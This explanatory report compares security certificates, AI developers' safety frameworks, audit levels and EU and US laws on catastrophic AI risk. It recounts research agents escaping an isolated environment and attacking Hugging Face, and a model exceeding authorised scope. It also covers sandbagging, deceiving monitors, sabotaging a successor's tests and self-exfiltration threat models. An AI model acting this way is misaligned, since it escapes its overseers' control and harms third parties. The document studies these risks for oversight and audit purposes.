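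The SOC 2 report and the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate seem never to have covered the research systems where the attack began, so the attack does not show that either failed. Both documents concern customer data and the operation of OpenAI's products, which OpenAI says the events did not affect.

The SOC 2 report could not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, whatever its scope, because its period ended eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But agents had already gained unintended internet access in May and administrator-level access to an internal software service on 26 June. If OpenAI had included its research systems in the report's scope, there would have been something to find within the period.

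The scope of OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to interpret. OpenAI listed the certificate in June 2026, so it was in place before the attack. A model that OpenAI kept for internal research is outside the scope if "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products, but it may be inside if the phrase describes only the products. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and whether the certificate covers that use of the model depends on whether its scope includes testing on research infrastructure.

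Even if the scope included everything, OpenAI might not have broken the standard, because a company can meet it and still have a serious incident. To decide, the certifier would have to find out whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of running these evaluations with fewer safeguards, and what it had decided to do about that risk.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Six months before the attack, Brundage and colleagues had described this kind of omission, which they call "portfolio blindness." It occurs when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one, such as an internal research model. The finding may be correct for the first system, but it will mislead readers who apply it to the whole company.

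Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, leads AVERI, a non-profit that calls for independent safety audits of frontier AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported on its launch in January. A paper from AVERI proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They would also assess misuse, information security, social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, and unintended behaviour, which includes misalignment and loss of control. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much access auditors get and how much they can conclude.

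| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically weeks; use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
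| AAL-2 | Months; some access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
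| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Fortune compares AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI developers already use. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

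An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would almost certainly have missed the danger to Hugging Face, because the auditors would have examined a different system. An AAL-2 audit would have had a fair chance of finding it. Its auditors interview staff in several departments and read about past incidents, and somebody at OpenAI had known since late May that an agent was reaching the internet. But the auditors would have had to talk to that person's team. An AAL-3 audit would have covered the evaluations from the start, although its auditors could still have misjudged the early signs, as OpenAI's staff did.

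Deeper access would also improve the evidence about alignment. AAL-2 auditors would examine a model's inner workings for sandbagging, which testers may be unable to detect from its answers alone. AAL-3 auditors would add extensive interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internal calculations why it behaves as it does. Even then, Brundage and colleagues accept that the best available alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses. The upper levels mainly rule out deception by the company, and a model could still deceive both the auditors and a company that was completely open with them.

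Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits or benefit from them, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. But the paper is unusually frank about what each level would fail to detect. It also proposes that somebody other than the audited company pay for audits from AAL-3 upwards, which would remove an obvious reason for auditors to be lenient. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, is more reserved. It accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts", but says they cannot replace a company's internal safety processes.

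### Auditing the barriers instead of the aims

One could conclude from these limits that auditors should focus on the barriers around a model rather than on its aims. Nobody can inspect a model and certify what it is trying to do, but an auditor can already check whether an agent's computer has a route to the internet, whether its passwords expire, and whether monitoring software is running on every evaluation. Casper and Mindermann also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that companies would benefit a good deal from applying known safeguards consistently.

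The Hugging Face case gives this view considerable support. Many of the remedies OpenAI has announced are barriers, including stricter isolation and mandatory monitoring of its more capable models when they use tools during training and evaluation. OpenAI could have run its monitoring software in July without knowing more about its models' aims.

But the case also shows that a barrier can pass inspection and then fail. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. An auditor who repeated OpenAI's tests would probably have approved the environment. The rule of three has the same weakness here as in tests of behaviour, because 5,000 failed escape attempts by one model put no limit on the success rate of a more capable one. How strong a barrier needs to be also depends on how persistently the agent tries to get past it,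 and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up even on tasks that seemed impossible. Auditors therefore need some evidence about the model's behaviour to judge whether a barrier is strong enough.

Some of that evidence already exists. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators increasingly measure tendencies, such as how readily a model deceives. OpenAI also measured a tendency after the attack and found that the same model was over 100 times more dangerous in one setting than in another. Inspecting the isolated environment could never have revealed that difference, although measuring a tendency in one setting still falls far short of knowing a model's aims.

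Auditors could still begin with the barriers, since the methods are familiar. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. An auditor could check how long the activity continued after each severe alert that year, and set off a few unannounced alarms to see how the night shift responds. A competent SOC 2 auditor could do most of this now if the company included its research systems in the scope statement.

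## How AI developers' safety frameworks differ from security certification

A SOC 2 auditor with access to OpenAI's research systems could check that monitoring software ran during every evaluation, but would have no criterion for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. AI developers write such criteria themselves, in safety frameworks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three address both catastrophic misuse and misalignment, and no certificate described so far addresses both by name.

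### From a list of risks to a decision

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent. A safety framework deals with this in five steps:

1. The developer puts chemical weapons on its list of severe risks.
2. It sets a capability threshold, which states how much help is too much. Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
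3. It evaluates the model, for example by comparing how far novices get with the model and how far they get with a search engine.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the framework calls for particular safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.
5. Senior managers decide whether to continue training, release the model or wait.

To get certified, a company shows that it has the standard's controls, whatever its models can do. Under a safety framework, the controls depend on what the model can do. A weak model may need hardly any, and a stronger one may need safeguards that nobody has built yet.

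### Misalignment in the three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one AI that automates research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons.

An AI system reaches the misalignment threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies. For example, a model that writes the safety tests for its successor could leave out a test the successor would fail.

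Anthropic's plan for this threshold is mostly to report on it. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. The case on misalignment in its August *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The case therefore depends heavily on the first of these claims, which rests partly on alignment tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outsiders can at least see where this argument is weakest, which they cannot do with a certificate.

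OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

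Misalignment has no threshold in that version. OpenAI treats it as one of the ways a capable model could cause severe harm, so a model may need safeguards against its own behaviour as well as against malicious users. The company can argue, for instance, that the model cannot act on its own long enough to do damage, or that human overseers would catch it. OpenAI lists sandbagging and self-replication separately as research topics, also without thresholds.

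OpenAI has added to this since its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. This is a better test than using human testers, because the attackers improve along with the models that the environment has to contain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

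The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. It addresses the risk that a model could understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. As a first safeguard, it suggests using software to monitor the model's written reasoning. This works only while the model needs to write out its reasoning and what it writes reflects its actual reasoning. Google DeepMind accepts that more capable models will need other safeguards. The framework also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

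### Safety frameworks and certificates compared

| | Safety framework | SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A model, or a group of similar models, with its safeguards | An organisation's controls or management system |
| Source of harm | People who misuse or steal the model, and the model itself | Mostly intruders, mistakes and failed procedures; under ISO/IEC 42001, whatever the company identifies |
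| Trigger | A model nears or reaches a threshold; Anthropic also reports at fixed intervals | The calendar, usually once a year |
| Evidence | Tests of abilities and behaviour, tests of safeguards, a written argument | Policies, records, interviews and samples |
| Assessor | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | An independent auditor whom the company pays |
| Consequence of failure | The developer may delay training or release | An adverse opinion, or a suspended certificate |
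| Publicity | The framework is public, and so are some findings, often with redactions | The certificate is usually public; a SOC 2 report normally goes only to customers |

Certification is stronger mainly in who does the assessing and what happens when a company fails to comply. A certifier can suspend a certificate against the company's wishes, whereas nobody outside an AI developer can use its safety framework to stop a release, although some laws now require developers to publish and follow such frameworks. Safety frameworks are stronger in what they assess and the evidence they use, because they involve testing what the model can do.

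### GPT-6 Astra and the SOC 2 auditor

In August 2026, OpenAI thought its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so it ran more evaluations. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing it at every stage. The designation meant Astra needed stronger safeguards, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

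OpenAI's last SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June, before any of this happened. If the next one covers the following year and the same products, the accountant will treat Astra as a change to the API and ChatGPT. If that change is in the sample, the accountant will look for a record that somebody tested and approved it, as they would for a new billing page. Astra's ability to break into well-protected systems would not count as a failed control.

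The accountant might also find that a contractor who left in August could still log in to a production system in October. The team that evaluates Astra's cyber abilities could easily miss this, because it studies the model rather than staff access. If the login gave access to Astra's weights, the lapse would matter far more than it would have a year earlier.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would come closer to addressing the question, because such an important change calls for a new risk assessment. The auditor could object if the assessment was missing, but no clause would help them judge whether Critical was the right label.

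The outcome would also have been different under Anthropic's policy, where Astra's cyber abilities would not have crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with others in separate documents. Still, AI developers choose which risks their safety frameworks cover, much as companies do under ISO/IEC 42001.

### RAND's five security levels

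A developer's filters and monitoring are useless once thieves have copied the model's weights. Safety frameworks therefore rely on ordinary information security, and several set their requirements using security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), defines each of these security levels (SLs) by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

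| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional who takes an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber agency in a routine operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
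| SL5 | One of the top agencies in a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND researchers thought that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and that developers would need help from national-security agencies to achieve it.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is likely to be necessary at two of its thresholds, for novel chemical or biological weapons and for automated research. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Its own plan for novel weapons is protection at least as strong as its present standard, ASL-3, which the policy doesn't translate into a RAND level. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 for its weapons and cyber levels,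 SL3 once AI substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 once AI can fully automate it. OpenAI's version 2 lists security controls without using RAND's scale. None of the three companies claims in its framework to have reached SL4.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is weak evidence of a developer's RAND security level, which is defined by the kind of attacker the developer can stop. The ISO standard doesn't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop, so one certified developer might withstand a criminal gang and another only a lone opportunist. No accredited body certifies developers against RAND's scale.

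### Where auditors can contribute

Much of the work of protecting model weights is still familiar to auditors. Anthropic (2026) publicly lists the security controls it planned for ASL-3, including central logging, outside penetration tests, approval by more than one person for access to the weights, and records of where software came from, for which it mentions SLSA. It also planned a risk-based approach "aligned with ISO 27001". A SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 auditor could examine nearly all of this if the company put its research systems in scope. Even the less common controls, such as fake model weights that set off an alarm when an intruder touches them, would be easy to test.

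In its framework, OpenAI likewise expects outside auditors to check its security controls regularly. In both cases, a certificate could support the claim that the weights are hard to steal, but not claims about what the model refuses to do or about its alignment.

Anthropic also commissions a review that resembles a certification audit. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time and went to the board, but would not assess whether its conclusion was correct. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has much the same limit.

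Without an agreed standard for evidence, two competent reviewers can read the same safety argument and disagree about whether it is good enough. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards, with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for technical safeguards. An auditor could then fail a safety argument that relied on a single test the model probably recognised as a test.

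### Developers as their own examiners

In security certification, outsiders write the standard and apply it. With a safety framework, the developer usually writes the standard, applies it, chooses the tests and interprets the results. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example of how much discretion this gives a developer.

The threshold is reached if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, meaning two years of ordinary progress in one, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a combined ninefold increase. Double that rate would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year.

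Staff can't measure this number directly, so they have to estimate what progress would have been without AI and how much of the change to attribute to automation. In July 2026 Anthropic also revised the definition to settle a doubtful case. Under the revision, the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

The non-profit METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future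 models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before that statement and gives Anthropic's uncertain view that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner says both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the statement to the regulator is about the company's research as a whole.

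The distinction could affect whether an external review is required. Anthropic guarantees one if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. It also promises a public or private review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the reviewers, requests one. If the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has, it is unclear whether Anthropic must get a review without such a request.

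METR's review shows that outside scrutiny can work without a guarantee. Its staff had about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. This makes it financially more independent than an accountant whom the company pays. The public saw less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but readers can't check it.

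Self-assessment has some value. In 2024 Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including evaluations that it finished three days late and some that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A certification auditor might have found the late evaluations but would probably have missed the lack of those techniques.

Goals that developers set for themselves are also more credible when they include a benchmark. Anthropic's safety roadmap included a goal to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October 2026, nearly three months early, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but the benchmark came from outside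 participants.

The people who do this work are employees, so management can reorganise them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

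The current version requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their precautions.

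Suppose three developers are about to finish such models. Two have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none. Anthropic, one of the first two, is not clearly in the lead and cannot say that all its competitors are careful, so neither commitment applies, even though only one rival is careless. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic says it may still pause in any circumstances, though it hasn't promised to.

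In its defence, Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do research on the best models. The argument is serious, and the old promise would have been hard to keep in the situation it was written for. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

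In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He thinks this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." That seems fair for most of the policy, though the reporting and review duties are specific enough for an outsider to notice if Anthropic neglected them.

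Certification partly addresses this problem. A company that drops a required control can lose its certificate, and it can't change ISO/IEC 27001 to avoid that. By contrast, Anthropic's board can change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's only commitment to outsiders about such changes is to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

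### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also hold a model back without having promised to. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI has since confirmed it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

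This is probably the best evidence that a developer's internal safety process can work. The problem was misalignment, not misuse, the evidence came from tests of the model's behaviour, and the company lost a flagship product in a competitive market as a result. None of the certificates described so far has led to anything comparable. A SOC 2 auditor would have had no reason to object to the release, and AIUC-1's testers examine an agent that a vendor has already built on a finished model.

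The decision is weaker evidence about the written framework. Version 2 has no threshold for a model that exceeds its authority, so OpenAI seems to have relied on the alignment requirements it tightened after July. A company can relax such requirements within months of adding them. The delay was also fairly short, if a headline on the page of Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) is right. It dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved the model's predecessor. Techkoll is a Swedish site whose articles are written by an AI and reviewed by an editor. Seven weeks may have been enough to fix the problem, but outsiders would need the test results for both models to know.

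Anthropic made a similar choice on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January. It is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said no particular safety risk had caused it.

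The company that had dropped its pledge to pause did pause nine months later, less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, when investors had strong reason to want new products. The two cases suggest that a developer's written promises are a poor guide to what it will do. The promises still matter, because a customer or government that has to plan ahead can't rely on a decision executives haven't made yet.

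### Outside grades for the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades the text of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 criteria to twelve of them. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. In SaferAI's ratings that year, Anthropic had 35 percent, OpenAI 33 and Google DeepMind 20. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other frameworks would have reached only 52 percent, so much of what the graders wanted was not in any of the frameworks.

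The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades the companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, eight independent experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's.

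| | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | The text of the framework | The company's documents and conduct |
| Anthropic | 35 percent | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33 percent | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20 percent | C |

A company could score well with SaferAI by publishing an excellent framework and ignoring it. The institute's index does consider conduct, but the institute takes sides. Techkoll reports that on 18 November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The independent panel reduces that concern, but the institute still chooses the indicators. Both sets of grades also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Dropping the pledge to pause would presumably lower Anthropic's score, and the new provisions for outside review might raise it.

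On the coverage scale, which uses different questions, all three frameworks get "yes, partly, partly, partly" for both catastrophic misuse and misalignment. They name both risks, but each developer can rewrite its own requirements, decides how much outsiders may test, and chooses whether a bad result delays a release. AIUC-1 does equally well on misuse. The frameworks do better on misalignment than any standard or certificate described so far, even though the companies that have to follow them also wrote them.

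## How laws use standards, audits and certificates for catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and penalise a developer for breaking its own. These frameworks were once voluntary, and developers still choose most of what goes in them. European lawmakers rely more on standards and treat a product that meets an approved standard as meeting the law. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate does not count under any of these laws as proof that a developer has dealt with catastrophic misuse or misalignment.

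### Harmonised standards in the EU's AI Act

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

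For example, a company might sell software for ranking job applicants. If it follows a harmonised standard on human oversight, an inspector who doubts that recruiters can overrule the software in practice has to show that they can't. If the company doesn't follow the standard, it has to persuade the inspector that its own method satisfies a fairly general paragraph of the Act.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. For example, prEN 18282, the draft on cybersecurity, could help a provider with the Act's rules on attacks but not with its rules on internal faults. Other standards bring no presumption, however respected they are. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor the label "European Standard" on a document such as ETSI EN 304 223 brings one.

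Following a harmonised standard can also reduce outside scrutiny. A provider of biometric systems may assess its own conformity if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. Most providers of systems for hiring, credit scoring and similar uses assess themselves either way.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This gives the drafters in CEN and CENELEC's joint committee sixteen more months for the first group and twelve for the second. They have to finish before the new dates, because the Commission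 must assess each standard before publishing its reference, and companies then need time to change their products. If a standard is late again, the duties will still start, and companies will have to prove compliance by other means unless the Commission writes its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

The delay will probably do little for severe risk, because the Act deals with the most capable models separately.

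### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

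Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code lists misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals among the possible sources of loss of control. Signatories must also consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. None of the standards groups described earlier is clearly responsible for measuring these propensities.

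A signatory writes a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then evaluates the model against them, adds safeguards where necessary, and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. It should not go ahead while the risk is unacceptable by those criteria. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it could excuse the developer of an unusual model that most needs outside evaluation.

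The signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it must withstand, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Its measures against insiders must also address models that might copy out their own weights or sabotage the developer's work. The Code therefore requires security engineers to treat the AI system itself as a possible threat, which ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't.

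No certificate can show compliance with the chapter. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could support only the claims about security, as with a developer's own framework. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for these models exists, but even the Code brings no presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

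### What three US states count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law on frontier AI safety. It was signed on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its thresholds for a catastrophic risk are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (United States Studies Centre, *Landmark laws for AI transparency*).

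New York adopted nearly the same definition when it amended its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as a common regulatory model. In the New York and Illinois texts, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

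- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The first item is catastrophic misuse. The second applies to a cyberattack only when the model acts without human oversight, so it would seem to exclude an attack on a hospital network by a model that a criminal gang supervised closely. The same attack would count if the gang let the model work alone. The definition is therefore weaker on cyber misuse than on weapons. The third item covers loss of control whatever its cause, including a misaligned model that escapes without anybody's help.

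The legal thresholds are much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An accident that killed 200 people would meet Illinois's threshold for catastrophe but not OpenAI's for severe harm, so a developer can't assume that its own framework covers everything the law does.

All this applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Neither condition depends on whether a model has customers. In New York and Illinois, a large developer's framework must address internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state, normally every three months. These provisions apply to the kind of research model that OpenAI's SOC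 2 report omitted.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrower. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring is reportable without an injury, but only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported. Nobody seems to have been physically hurt, so it probably wasn't reportable as loss of control. The evaluation was designed to test cyber skills rather than deception, which favours reporting, but a regulator would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

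### The clause on national and international standards

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill digest reproduced by CalMatters. The Illinois wording is almost identical, and New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same subject. None of these clauses names a specific standard.

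Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the duty as documenting a developer's alignment with standards. That is a little stronger than the digest's wording, under which a developer could truthfully describe an approach that incorporates very little of them. For example, it could write that it based its risk process on NIST's framework and its security on ISO/IEC 27001, without mentioning sandbagging in either case. An ISO certificate would help show that the statement was true, but it would not satisfy the separate duties to set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and to apply safeguards.

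The rule against misleading statements may be more useful. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that advertised its SOC 2 report as evidence that its model couldn't help make a nerve agent would be taking a legal risk.

New York and Illinois set the same maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for them. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, these penalties equal 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that enforcement in New York starts in January 2027.

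Developers can be penalised for breaking their own frameworks, so a precise promise is legally riskier than a vague one. If a developer promises to test every model for sabotage each month, skipping a month violates the law, but it probably wouldn't if the developer had only promised to test "as appropriate". A developer may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

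### Annual audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party for an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws, and dates the signing to 6 July 2026.

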